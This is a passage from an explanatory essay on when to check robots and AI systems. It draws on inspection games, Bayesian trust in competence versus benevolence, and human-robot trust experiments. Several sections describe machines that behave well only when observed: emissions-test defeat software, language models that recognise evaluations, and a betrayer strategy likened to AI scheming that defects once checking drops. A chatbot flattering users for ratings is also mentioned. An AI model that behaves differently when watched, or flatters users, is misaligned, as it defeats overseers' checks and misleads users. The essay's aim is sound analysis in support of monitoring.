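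Suppose she inspects a share q<sub>P</sub> of plans and watches a share q<sub>E</sub> of executions, never both on the same trip. Compared with a trip on which she does neither, the risky plan costs the robot 10 more if she inspects the plan and 13 more if she watches the execution. When she does neither, the risky plan is better for the robot by 17.80 − 13.54 = 4.26. The safe plan is therefore the better choice for the robot if

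10q<sub>P</sub> + 13q<sub>E</sub> > 4.26

If she only inspects plans, she must inspect more than 42.6% of them. If she only watches executions, she must watch more than 32.8%. She can also combine the two, for example by inspecting 20% of plans and watching 18% of executions. The general formula gives the same results, with g = 4.26 and F = 5.74 for plans or 8.74 for executions.

She can inspect 42.6% of plans at an average cost of 0.40 a trip, or watch fewer trips, 32.8% of executions, at a much higher average cost of 2.62. Sengupta and colleagues say that her best policy lies on the boundary. With their costs, it is at the end where she only inspects plans.

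This advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is that the cost of reading a plan is proportional to the time the computer took to produce it, but a plan that takes a fifth of a second to compute may take a person a long time to understand. The second is that the robot never shows her one plan and carries out another. If it could, inspecting plans would deter nothing, and she would have to watch the robot itself.

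The boundary is also sensitive to the penalty of 20, which they chose and didn't measure. She would need to inspect only 14.2% of plans if the penalty were 40, but 85.2% if it were 15. If it were below about 14.3, even inspecting every plan would not be enough, because a robot whose plan she rejects doesn't have to make the journey, and that saving would outweigh the penalty.

### With and without commitment

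On the boundary, the supervisor checks a robot that always behaves safely. No single check is worth its cost to her, so on each trip she would rather skip it. The boundary rate therefore works only if she can commit to it and the robot, or its maker, knows that she has. The following table compares her average loss per trip when she can commit with her loss in the mixed equilibrium, where she can't:

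| | She inspects plans | She can only watch executions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of checking, with or without commitment | 42.6% | 32.8% |
| Her loss with commitment | 0.40 | 2.62 |
| Share of risky plans without commitment | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Her loss without commitment | 0.99 | 8.65 |
| Her loss if she commits to checking every trip | 0.95 | 8.00 |

She checks equally often whether or not she commits to a checking rate. If she commits, the robot responds to her rate by always choosing the safe plan. If she doesn't, it uses the risky plan just often enough to make checking worthwhile for her. When she can inspect plans, that is only one trip in 20. When she has to watch executions, each check is so burdensome that the robot can use the risky plan on more than two trips in five before she would want to check more.

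The objection to the mixed equilibrium is therefore a strong one when checks are expensive. But Sengupta and colleagues recommend the same checking rate as that equilibrium, so they can avoid it only if the supervisor is bound to that rate. A hospital could bind her by having software randomly pick the trips she checks and having her manager look at the log. If she decides each time whether to check, she will probably check less often as safe trips accumulate.

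Her checking rate deters the maker only once the maker learns what it is, either from her or from the plans she rejects. If she checks 60% of plans but the maker believes she checks 30%, the robot will use the risky plan and she will keep catching it.

She should also stay well above the boundary, because at exactly 42.6% both plans have the same expected payoff for the robot, and her estimate of its payoffs may be wrong. Inspecting 50% of plans would raise her average loss only from 0.40 to 0.48, but inspecting 40% would lead the robot to use the risky plan every time and raise her average loss to 12.73.

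### When the robot does not know its supervisor

The published boundary uses only the strict supervisor's payoffs, even though the robot is assumed not to know which supervisor it has. If the robot considers both supervisors equally likely, an inspected risky plan has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the average payoff from proposing it is −18.54 instead of −23.54.

Inspection then lowers the robot's payoff by only 5 on average, instead of 10. To deter the robot from the risky plan, strict supervisors must inspect more than about 85% of plans (4.26/5). If they can only watch executions, they must watch about 66%. How often lenient supervisors check makes no difference, because they would let the risky plan go ahead anyway.

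If *r* is the share of supervisors who would allow the risky plan, the remaining strict supervisors must inspect a fraction 0.426/(1 − *r*) of plans to deter the robot. Once *r* is above about 57%, they can't deter it even by inspecting every plan. The game then has an equilibrium in fixed choices, in which the robot always proposes the shared tray, strict supervisors always inspect the plan and send it back, and lenient ones never look.

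Sengupta and colleagues suggest that fewer supervisors need the boundary when many are lenient. But those who do need it have to check more, because the lenient ones make the risky plan a better bet. At even odds, commitment still helps a strict supervisor who inspects plans, but it reduces her loss only from 0.99 to 0.81.

She could tell the robot that she doesn't allow coffee and parcels on one tray. In this game a lenient supervisor gains nothing by pretending to be strict, so the robot's planner could treat the statement as true, and the required rate would fall back to 42.6%. She would still have to check sometimes, since the robot would save a trip by breaking the rule when she wasn't looking. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, a later version of the paper, argues that telling the robot one's preferences may not be enough, because its users'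 demands can conflict. The robot would then need a way to report the conflict and persuade the supervisor that its behaviour was reasonable.

### How students divided their time

Sengupta and colleagues also tested whether people find a good rate of checking on their own. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine having an hour to divide between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students saw the payoffs and a warning that the robot might choose the easier, riskier plan depending on how long they monitored it. To keep the task simple, the researchers combined inspecting plans and watching executions into a single option. The best choice was to monitor for 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes.

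In the first trial, 18 students monitored more than they needed to and gave up money they could have earned by grading. Nine monitored too little, and the robot used the risky plan and failed at its task. Only five came close to the best choice.

The students did five trials and saw their results after each one. They soon gave up extreme choices, such as monitoring for the whole hour. Fifteen of them did well on average but kept trying less monitoring, until the robot switched to the risky plan and they lost heavily. Of the 30 who explained their method, 12 described the task as an optimisation problem, and others said they had used trial and error.

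The versions of the paper differ on how much the students learned. The first describes their choices in the last two trials as clustered around the optimum. The later one, by Zahedi and colleagues, reports that the choices in the final trial still differed from the optimum by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0052), and concludes that people can't find the optimum without help. That conclusion seems too strong. Zahedi's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), estimates that about 55% of students had come within 0.05 of the optimum after the fourth trial. And because monitoring slightly too little is so much worse than monitoring slightly too much, a sensible person unsure of the exact optimum would monitor a little more than 0.327 of the hour.

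In a second experiment, 26 students watched a simulated delivery step by step and could leave at any time to earn points by labelling images. The researchers told half of them that they needed to watch at least 10 steps to keep the robot safe. Over seven rounds, this group stayed closer to the recommended number than the other group. In the last round, its average was statistically equivalent to the recommendation, to within 2.5 steps. The dissertation gives the same test statistic (1.78) for two results with p-values of 0.004 and 0.279, which can't be right for both, so the exact significance levels may be unreliable.

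These experiments are better evidence about people than about robots, because the researchers programmed the robot to use the risky plan when monitoring fell too low. The participants were students at one university, and most finished the first experiment within five minutes. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was playful and that students could take risks without fearing for their money or reputation. In the second experiment, participants earned 60 cents for every 100 points, but negative points didn't reduce their basic payment of $5. A supervisor whose job is at stake might monitor much more than these students did.

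The experiments also replaced random checks with a length of time spent watching. Watching a random third of deliveries from start to finish is different from watching the first third of every delivery, where she will catch every shared tray if the robot loads the tray during that time and none if it loads the tray later. A robot that could tell when she had left could wait until then to load the tray, but the boundary was worked out for a robot that must choose its plan before it knows whether she will look.

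### Which machines respond to observation

Many machines, such as thermostats and fixed navigation programs, do the same thing in the same circumstances whether or not anyone is watching. Checking can't deter such a machine, so a supervisor who checks a random 42.6% of its trips is making a mistake. If every trip carries the same risk, she should check all of them when the error rate is above the threshold in the previous section and none when it is below.

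The robot in the delivery example could easily be of this kind. Software that looks for the most efficient plan would choose the shared tray every time, however often she rejected it, unless somebody added her rule or the penalty to its calculations. Zahedi and colleagues agree that robots have no human motives such as laziness, but they expect a robot to deviate because it has more than one party to satisfy. For example, a ride-sharing car's operator may instruct it to take the shortest route while its passenger wants to avoid hills, and a rented robot may save time on one customer's job to get to the next.

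Zahedi and colleagues contrast this with the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which the robot's only aim is to serve one person's interests, but it is uncertain what those are. The robot doesn't need to be deterred, because it has a reason to let her switch it off: her wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do something she wouldn't want. Zahedi and colleagues point out that the assumption that the robot serves only one person fails once it also works for a company or for other customers.

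With commercial products, it is usually the maker that responds to checking, and it may adjust its software every few months for all its customers at once. It then responds to the average rate of checking across all of them. Suppose 50 hospitals lease the same robot for equal numbers of trips, and the maker will give up the shortcut only if it expects checks on at least 20% of trips. A supervisor who watches every trip at one hospital raises the average by only 2 percentage points. Each hospital would like the others to do the checking, so they may all check too little. A shared inspector or a regulator could commit to a rate more easily than any single hospital.

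Makers have also built products that behave differently during an inspection. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The company admitted it. More tests of the same kind would not have deterred Volkswagen, because the cars passed all of them, which in the inspection game means that the chance of detecting the violation was zero. Researchers found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

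An AI model could learn to behave differently when observed, without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble a check. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. A model that can recognise a test has the information it would need to behave differently in one, but it may not do so.

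To look for such a difference in her own robot, the hospital supervisor could compare the trips she watches live with a random sample that she reviews afterwards from corridor cameras the robot has no access to. If it took the shortcut on 2 of 100 trips she watched live and 12 of 100 she reviewed later, its behaviour probably depends on whether she is watching. If the two rates were about the same, she would have less reason to think her checks deter shortcuts. The comparison is only fair if she also chooses the live trips at random, since she may tend to watch the robot at quiet times, when it has less to gain from a shortcut.

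## Judging competence and benevolence separately

Suppose the supervisor finds from the corridor recordings that a delivery went wrong on a trip she didn't watch. A single reliability figure counts this as one error, whether the robot lacked competence or its maker had put speed before the ward's interests. The two causes need different remedies, though, because a better map helps a robot that gets lost but doesn't stop one from taking a forbidden shortcut. The causes also have different implications for the trips she doesn't see, since a robot with a bad map gets lost whether or not she is watching.

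### A belief in two parts

Let *b* be the probability that the robot is benevolent, which here means that it serves the ward as well as it can even when nobody is watching. A benevolent robot still fails on 5% of unwatched trips, because its competence isn't perfect. A non-benevolent one fails on 50% of them. If the supervisor starts with *b* at 0.9, the reliability she should expect on unwatched trips is

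0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

She uses Bayes' rule to revise *b* after new evidence. She multiplies the probability of each kind of robot by the chance that such a robot would have produced what she saw, then rescales the products to add up to 1. After one unwatched failure, the product is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the benevolent robot and 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 for the non-benevolent one. The new value of *b* is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47, and the reliability she should expect falls to about 0.71.

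If she had kept a running average instead, with 181 good trips out of 200, one more failure would have lowered it only from 90.5% to 90.0%. The two-part belief falls much further because the failure changes her view of which kind of robot she has, and that affects every later trip.

In odds, which make the arithmetic easier, she starts at 9 to 1 in favour of benevolence. Each unwatched failure divides the odds by 10, and each unwatched success multiplies them by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. After one failure, she needs four successes in a row to recover her original trust in its benevolence. A second failure would instead lower *b* to about 0.08 and the expected reliability to about 54%. With the costs in the earlier phone-call example, she should phone the ward about each trip after the first failure, and carry the trays herself after the second.

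These large swings depend on the assumption that a non-benevolent robot fails half the time. If it failed on only 10% of unwatched trips, one failure would lower *b* from 0.90 to 0.82 and hardly change the expected reliability. A maker that rarely cuts corners is therefore hard to tell from an honest one, although it does less damage.

She also has to find out how the unwatched trips went. If she relies on complaints, and only half of the failures lead to one, a trip without a complaint multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of 1.9. She would then need nine such trips to offset one complaint.

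### What watched trips can and cannot show

If the robot behaved the same way on every trip, she wouldn't need the idea of benevolence. She could say that its reliability is either 95% or 50% and get the same numbers. She needs the belief about benevolence because a non-benevolent robot may behave well when she watches.

Suppose a robot that isn't benevolent fails only 5% of the time when watched, just like a benevolent one. A watched success is then equally likely from either kind of robot, so Bayes' rule leaves *b* unchanged. After she watches a thousand successful trips on the screen, *b* is still 0.9. Those trips are good evidence that the robot can find the ward, but not evidence of what it does when she isn't watching.

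A non-benevolent robot may not always detect that she is watching. If it does so 80% of the time, it fails on 14% of watched trips, and a watched success multiplies the odds that it is benevolent by about 1.1. She would need six or seven watched successes to learn as much as she would from one unwatched success.

The kind of check therefore matters as well as the number. The robot's software may detect when the supervisor is following it live. A phone call to the ward after the robot arrives can't affect the trip, so it gives evidence about unwatched behaviour, provided the robot couldn't predict the call and the nurse can see the kind of failure in question. A nurse can see a wrong tray, but the supervisor needs the corridor recordings to detect a shortcut.

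Watched trips can still affect her view of benevolence indirectly after a failure. Suppose she is also unsure about competence, and gives the robot a 0.9 chance of being competent and, independently, a 0.9 chance of being benevolent. An incompetent robot fails half the time, watched or not, and for simplicity this holds whether or not it is benevolent. A competent but non-benevolent robot fails half the time when unwatched and 5% of the time when watched.

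| What she has seen | Competent | Benevolent | Expected reliability when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 86% |
| One unwatched failure | 0.63 | 0.63 | 63% |
| The failure, then five watched successes | 0.98 | 0.48 | 71% |
| The failure, then three watched successes and two watched failures | 0.10 | 0.86 | 52% |

The unwatched failure counts equally against competence and benevolence. Five good trips on the screen then show that the robot can do the job. This makes bad aims a more likely explanation for the earlier failure, so *b* falls from 0.63 to 0.48 although nothing else has gone wrong. Two failures on the screen have the opposite effect, because a robot that gets lost while she watches probably got lost the first time too. She should expect worse service from it but has less reason to suspect the maker.

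### Whose benevolence?

Many philosophers would object to the second column of probabilities. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) bases the objection on several accounts of trust between people, including Baier's, which requires good will. Karen Jones adds an expectation that the other person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Russell Hardin requires a belief that the other person's interests include one's own. An AI system has no good will and no motive to act on anyone's behalf, so on these accounts people can rely on it but can't trust it.

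*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and expected the phrase to serve as ethics washing, which is talk about ethics used in place of binding rules. Others worry that people who call a machine trustworthy will stop holding its developers responsible. The review also lists several philosophers who disagree, and who adapt theories of trust to AI or treat trust in AI as different from trust in people.

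A common reply is that people can direct their trust at the machine's supplier, which consists of people who can have aims and break promises. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology for its functions and also trust its supplier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the word "trust" for AI assistants in a broader sense than most philosophers do, but accepts their warning that the word encourages people to see the technology as human.

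The philosophers seem to be right that the delivery robot isn't moved by the thought that anyone is counting on it. The two-part belief, though, requires only a tendency to serve the ward less well when nobody is watching, and a maker's instructions can produce one. Hardin's account even fits the maker fairly well, since a company that wants the hospital to renew its lease has a reason to look after the hospital's interests. But that reason covers only the failures that the hospital could discover and trace to the company. Mayer and colleagues excluded profit motives from benevolence, and a maker that behaves well only to keep the lease might cut corners where nobody can see.

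The supervisor needs to decide whose aims she is judging, because this determines which robots her evidence applies to. If the shortcut comes from the maker's software, one unwatched failure lowers *b* for every robot that runs it, including those that have never failed. If the hospital's own managers set the robot to put speed first, other hospitals with the same model have no reason to worry, and complaining to the maker won't help. If the cause is a worn wheel on one robot, the failure is a matter of competence and is little evidence about the other robots. A software update can also make old evidence outdated.

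An AI system that learns from data may serve its users badly without anyone intending it. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings may flatter them because they rate flattery highly, even if its developers wanted honest answers. A user deciding when to check the chatbot can treat this like a bad aim, since the chatbot will fail in ways that competence alone doesn't explain, but she can't treat it that way when deciding whom to blame.

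### Purpose and willingness

Lee and See avoided the problem by replacing the three grounds for trust in people with three for automation. Performance replaces ability, process replaces integrity, and purpose replaces benevolence. Purpose concerns why the designers built the machine and whether the person is using it as they intended.

This gives the supervisor something to look up, since the contract may show whether the hospital pays for every delivery or only for those that arrive in good order. Paying for every delivery rewards speed. But if the designers' purpose was to advertise fast delivery times, the machine can fulfil it perfectly and still serve her badly. She has to ask both whether the machine achieves its purpose and whether that purpose suits her.

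Researchers who build software agents often use a different pair of beliefs. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*, divide trust into competence, a belief that the other party can produce the expected result, and willingness, a belief that it will actually do the task. They place ability under competence, and benevolence and integrity under willingness. Their model describes an agent's trust in a human teammate, but the division also applies to a person's trust in a robot. With this division, she doesn't have to decide whether a shortcut shows ill will or a broken promise, since either one makes the robot less likely to take the safe corridor.

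Their suggested measures show why benevolence is harder to judge than ability. An agent can estimate ability from times and scores. Benevolence takes time to develop, and they propose looking for favouritism, such as a person helping one agent more than others. A supervisor could similarly compare how well the robot serves her ward with how well it serves the ward where the maker takes visitors.

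*Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams*, by the same researchers, describes a study in which 54 people worked with artificial agents to collect supermarket products in a simple online world. The results suggested that people chose their tasks partly by weighing effort against reward. If so, willingness depends on circumstances as well as character. In the inspection game, too, the maker's choice of corridor depended on how often the supervisor watched. An estimate of *b* made at one rate of checking may therefore be wrong at another.

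### When a partner lets people down

The model treats a clumsy failure differently from a selfish one. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues tested whether people do the same in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022). Each of their 44 participants started with $50 and, in each of five rounds, lent a partner between $1 and $13. The partner then ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, and sent some of it back. Every participant saw recorded play, but some believed that the partner was a person in another room, and others that it was a small humanoid robot on the desk beside them.

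In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways:

- **Ability:** it ran into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- **Benevolence:** it collected mostly red boxes, whose earnings it could not share.
- **Integrity:** it played well but sent back less than it had promised.

The participant got the same amount back in each case, so only the apparent reason differed.

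Ratings of the partner's ability fell most when the partner played badly. Ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell after every kind of failure, and loans shrank too. The kind of failure made no detectable difference to these ratings or to the loans. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people noticed incompetence but thought less of a partner's motives whenever they lost money, even if the partner had only run into a wall.

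The experiment is too small to establish this. Three kinds of failure and two kinds of partner make six groups of about seven people each, and Alarcon and colleagues call the sample underpowered. They also suspect that participants were confused when the robot kept money, since a robot has no use for it. After the failures, participants lent more to the robot than to the human. The researchers had expected people to be harder on a robot that performed badly, because people tend to assume that machines don't make mistakes.

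### Coins entrusted to robots

In the trust game, an investor's single choice reflects both her trust and her willingness to cooperate. *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (Wu, Paeng et al., 2016) uses a game that separates them. Two players start each round with 10 coins each, and each entrusts between 1 and 10 of them to the other. Each then decides whether to keep the coins she has received or return them, and returned coins double in value. The number of coins a player entrusts measures her trust, and her decision whether to return the other player's coins measures her cooperation.

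In the experiment, 230 people recruited online played 16 rounds against what was described as either "a human opponent" or "a robot opponent". The same program played both parts, with added waiting time when it posed as a human. It began by entrusting 3 coins, increased the number while things went well, and returned the participant's coins unless the participant had cheated twice in a row. In round eight, it kept the coins without provocation if it had not already done so.

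Players at first entrusted an average of 5.0 coins to each opponent. Just before the betrayal, they entrusted 7.2 to the "robot" and 6.8 to the "human". The gap later widened. Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel (2016) write in *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework*, a shorter report on the study, that people tended to regain their trust in the robot but not in the human. Players returned coins to both at nearly the same rate.

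Yet when Wu and colleagues asked about trustworthiness, the players rated humans slightly higher than robots, by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Most players attributed sympathy and feelings to humans, and precision to robots. The simplest explanation for how they played is that precision mattered more than sympathy when coins were at stake, though part of the difference may come from rivalry rather than trust. Of those who faced a "human", 24% said they mainly wanted to beat their opponent, compared with 9% of those who faced a "robot", and a player who wants to win has an extra reason not to hand over coins that the other side might keep.

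The difference was also small. The reported statistical test appears to show that the gap changed over the rounds, which is a weaker result than a higher average for robots would be. The trend in coins was similar in a laboratory version with 32 students and a real robot on the table, but it was not statistically significant.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

A person may expect a machine to treat her well without feeling that she owes it anything. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on this, including a trust game with 403 participants in the United States. The first player could end the game at once, which gave both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chose between giving each player 70 points and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2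 cents. The first player can expect to gain by passing if she thinks the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%.

Participants knew whether they were playing with a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had done. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later repeated the trust game with 397 people in Japan. The table shows how often participants cooperated:

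| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first player | 74% | 78% |
| United States, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, first player | 68% | 79% |
| Japan, second player | 66% | 56% |

First players took the risk about as often with an AI as with a person. In the American sample, 55% of first players predicted that an AI would respond fairly, and 56% predicted that a person would. The philosophical doubts about machine benevolence had no visible effect on these predictions. The difference came from second players, who faced no risk because they already knew that their partner had cooperated. Three quarters of the American second players repaid a person, but only a third repaid an AI.

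Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply wanted to outdo a machine. They used the stag hunt, a game in which a player who lets down a cooperative partner earns more than that partner but less than she would have by cooperating. In this game, 80% of people cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, a difference that chance could explain. People took advantage of the AI only when doing so earned them more.

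In Japan, the gap between human and AI partners was smaller, and chance could explain it. Karpus and colleagues say that exploitation of cooperative AI is absent there, a stronger claim than their data support. When they combined the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma, 61% of the relevant participants in Japan cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person, so a modest effect may exist. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States. Japanese participants who had taken advantage of an AI also reported more guilt, 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among the Americans.

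These games are about machines that work for somebody else, such as another person's self-driving car in traffic. They are relevant to the supervisor because her robot has to deal with other people. If visitors learn that it always gives way, some will step in front of it and make her deliveries late, even though the robot is both competent and benevolent.

Other experiments found less trust in AI from the start. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a language model sometimes made decisions in place of a human partner. In all five games, including a trust game, people who faced the AI made choices that lowered payoffs. People therefore do not always trust AI and human partners equally. Whether they do may depend on whether they see the AI as a player in its own right or as a substitute for someone who could have decided in person.

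### Does perceived benevolence change checking?

Lending money and entrusting coins both expose a person to loss, but neither involves a decision to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) measured checking directly. Each of 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Half got a neutral chatbot, and the others got the same answers from a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered further help. A browser extension recorded which other sources they opened.

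Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people asked the chatbot further questions, consulted another AI or opened an ordinary website. But when the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (p = 0.030). Warmth doubled the estimated odds of agreement, though the data are consistent with anything from a very slight increase to a nearly fourfold one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them gave it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

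Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways a person's decision when they have looked at several sources that disagree. This would explain how warmth could affect the answer without affecting the search. But the result comes from one of many tests they ran, and warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. The chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7.

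Whether people opened ordinary websites to check depended much more on habit than on whether the chatbot was right, which had no detectable effect. Eighty-two people opened them on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to consult outside sources, as one would expect if trust reduces checking. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had just checked six answers and found three wrong might well report less trust as a result.

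A warm manner is also poor evidence of benevolence. A company can add emojis whatever its aims, so by Bayes' rule a friendly tone should leave *b* almost unchanged. The people who ignored the tone when deciding whether to check were therefore right, and it was a mistake for anyone to let it sway their final answer.

On this evidence, perceived benevolence affects what people say about a partner, and perhaps which answer they accept when unsure, but there is no good evidence that it changes how often they check. Higher general trust did go with less checking, but it was measured as a single score, which doesn't separate a belief that chatbots are competent from a belief that they are on the user's side. A better test would show people the same failure, tell some of them that the robot had a bad map and others that its maker had prioritized speed, and count their checks afterwards. If people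 reason as they should under the two-part belief, the second group would switch from watching the robot live to checks that it can't detect.

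## Checking less as the record grows, and how that can be exploited

The supervisor in the inspection game watches the same share of the robot's trips in her fiftieth week as in her first. People more often watch a new machine closely, then check it less once it has done well for a while. A maker who knows this can have the robot behave well until the checking drops. Han and colleagues use a repeated game to work out when checking less is worth the risk.

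### A player who stops checking every time

Their game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, except that a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player 2 instead of 3. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point per round. The machine could be a shop's chatbot, which cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by steering her towards more expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the chatbot.

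The trust-based strategy has four steps:

1. She starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round.
2. She keeps a count, adding one for every cooperative move she sees and subtracting one for every betrayal.
3. When the count reaches the trust threshold θ, she cooperates without looking, except that in each round she checks with probability *q*.
4. If a check uncovers a betrayal, she goes back to tit-for-tat and checks every round until the game ends.

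The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit this one. A player using it, here called the betrayer, cooperates until the count reaches θ and then defects in every remaining round. Perret and colleagues compare this to the worry that an AI system might scheme, behaving well during training and pursuing other goals once its developers stop watching closely.

In the default case, the game lasts 50 rounds, θ is 3, *q* is 25% and each check deducts 0.25 points. With an honest partner, a tit-for-tat player loses 12.5 points to checks, a quarter of the player's earnings. A player using the trust-based strategy checks in the first 3 rounds and in about 12 of the other 47, losing about 3.7 points in total. But if the partner starts to defect after the third round, the player has only a one in four chance of noticing in each round, so the betrayal lasts four rounds on average.

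| Her strategy | She earns with an honest partner | She earns with a betrayer | The betrayer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 37.5 | −10.5 | 4.3 |
| Trust-based | 46.3 | −12.8 | 10.3 |
| Always cooperates, never checks | 50 | −44 | 96.3 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, the trust-based strategy gains her about 9 points with an honest partner and loses her about 2 with a betrayer. Most of what she loses to the betrayer comes from step 4, because she goes on paying for checks on a partner that never cooperates again. She would do better to end the relationship. (The formula that Han and colleagues give for this case leaves out the check that finds the betrayal, but this changes her total by only a quarter of a point.)

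Raising θ only postpones the betrayal. It doesn't help her recognise a betrayer, because the betrayer behaves perfectly for as long as she checks every round. A threshold of 3 is also a weak test of competence. A robot that gets four trips in five right would reach it after five trips on average, whereas the supervisor in the phone-call example needed 71 perfect deliveries before she could safely stop phoning. After the threshold, her protection comes from *q*.

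### What keeps a trusted partner honest

With these numbers, the betrayer earns 10.3 points against a player who uses the trust-based strategy, much less than the 50 that an honest partner who never checks earns.

The difference comes from the remaining rounds. If each round has a 98% chance of leading to another, 49 more follow on average. A single betrayal gains the partner 1 point, but if she discovers it and cooperation ends for good, the partner loses about 49. Betrayal therefore lowers the partner's expected score as long as she checks more than one round in 49, or about 2%. In the inspection game with the shortcut, she had to watch more than 20% of trips, because a maker she caught lost only 4 points and kept its customer.

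The 2% figure assumes that cooperation never resumes, but under tit-for-tat it can. Suppose the partner defects until she catches it, cooperates in the next round while she retaliates, and then behaves well for the rest of the game. If she catches it after four rounds, it earns 3 points before the betrayal, 8 during it, −1 while she retaliates and 42 afterwards, for a total of 52, which is 2 more than an honest partner gets. To deter such a partner, she would have to check more than half the rounds. If she instead refused to deal with it again, checking 2% would be enough.

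No strategy in the model includes this kind of repentance. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that their players can never regain lost trust, and suggest that a partner hoping to exploit restored trust would first have to behave well for a long time. But the repentant partner has already made its profit, so it doesn't need her to trust it again. The same is largely true of a maker that apologises for the shortcut, removes it from the software and keeps the hospital's business.

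Han and colleagues also assume that the betrayer knows her θ exactly, which they call the worst case for trust. In practice, a company might have to study its customers to find out when they start checking less, and customers should avoid revealing it. The supervisor should still announce how often she checks, as advised earlier, because a high enough *q* deters better if the maker knows about it. Knowing θ only lets the maker predict when she will start checking less.

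### Which strategies spread

To find out which strategies would last, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who meet at random. Players can always cooperate, always defect, or use tit-for-tat, the trust-based strategy or the betrayer's strategy. From time to time, one player compares her average earnings with another's and may copy that player's strategy. Chance plays a large part in this choice. With the default settings, she copies someone who earns one point more per round only 52.5% of the time. Very occasionally, a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using, which then either dies out or takes over. A strategy's frequency is the share of time that the whole population uses it.

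When checking has no cost, the population mostly uses either tit-for-tat or the trust-based strategy. As the cost of checking rises, tit-for-tat quickly disappears, and the trust-based strategy is the most common up to a cost of about 0.3. Above that, most of the time everybody defects. Even at these higher costs, the population cooperates more often than it would if the two trust-based strategies didn't exist.

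The trust-based strategy can be displaced even though a betrayer who joins a population of trust-based players earns far less than they do. In the first table, when everyone is honest, a player who never checks earns 50 points and a trust-based player earns 46.3, so others gradually stop checking too. Once most players have stopped, a betrayer can earn 96 points from each of them. Careless users therefore put careful ones at risk by making betrayal profitable.

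The trust-based strategy's success also depends on the stakes. Han and colleagues multiply the game's payoffs by a factor while each check still deducts the same number of points. In a 20-round game with a tenth of the usual stakes, cooperation earns 2 points in total, the trust-based strategy loses 1.8 of them to checks, and the population mostly defects. The strategy does best at medium stakes. At a thousand times the usual stakes, betrayers take over because they gain more when trust is first established than others can make up in so few rounds. In longer games, the trust-based strategy remains the most common even when the stakes are high.

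Part of the change at very high stakes may come from players copying higher earners more often. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 also multiplies the differences between players' earnings, so players copy the higher earner almost every time instead of 52.5% of the time. The advice to be wary of a short relationship with a lot at stake is still sensible, because the partner has little future business to lose.

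### Why an intermediate rate does best

The choice of *q* is a trade-off between the cost of checking an honest partner and the time it takes to discover a betrayer. In the default game, it works out as follows:

| Checks after the third round | Cost of checks with an honest partner | Rounds a betrayal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 12.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10 |
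| 4% | 1.2 | 21 |

Going from checking every round to checking 25% of rounds saves nearly 9 points with an honest partner and gives a betrayer three more rounds, while going from 10% to 4% saves less than 1 point and gives a betrayer eleven more.

When she should stop checking depends on what share of partners would betray her. If she ends the relationship once she discovers a betrayal, she should check about 10% of rounds when one in ten partners would betray her, and about 29% when half would.

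Han and colleagues also find that an intermediate *q* makes the trust-based strategy most common in the population as a whole, unless checking is free. If trusting players check too rarely, tit-for-tat takes over when the cost of checking is low, betrayers when it is moderate, and constant defection when it is high. When the cost is low but trusting players hardly ever check, the population even cooperates less than it would if tit-for-tat were the only conditional strategy. These patterns also hold when θ is 5 or 10.

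### Weaker temptations and honest mistakes

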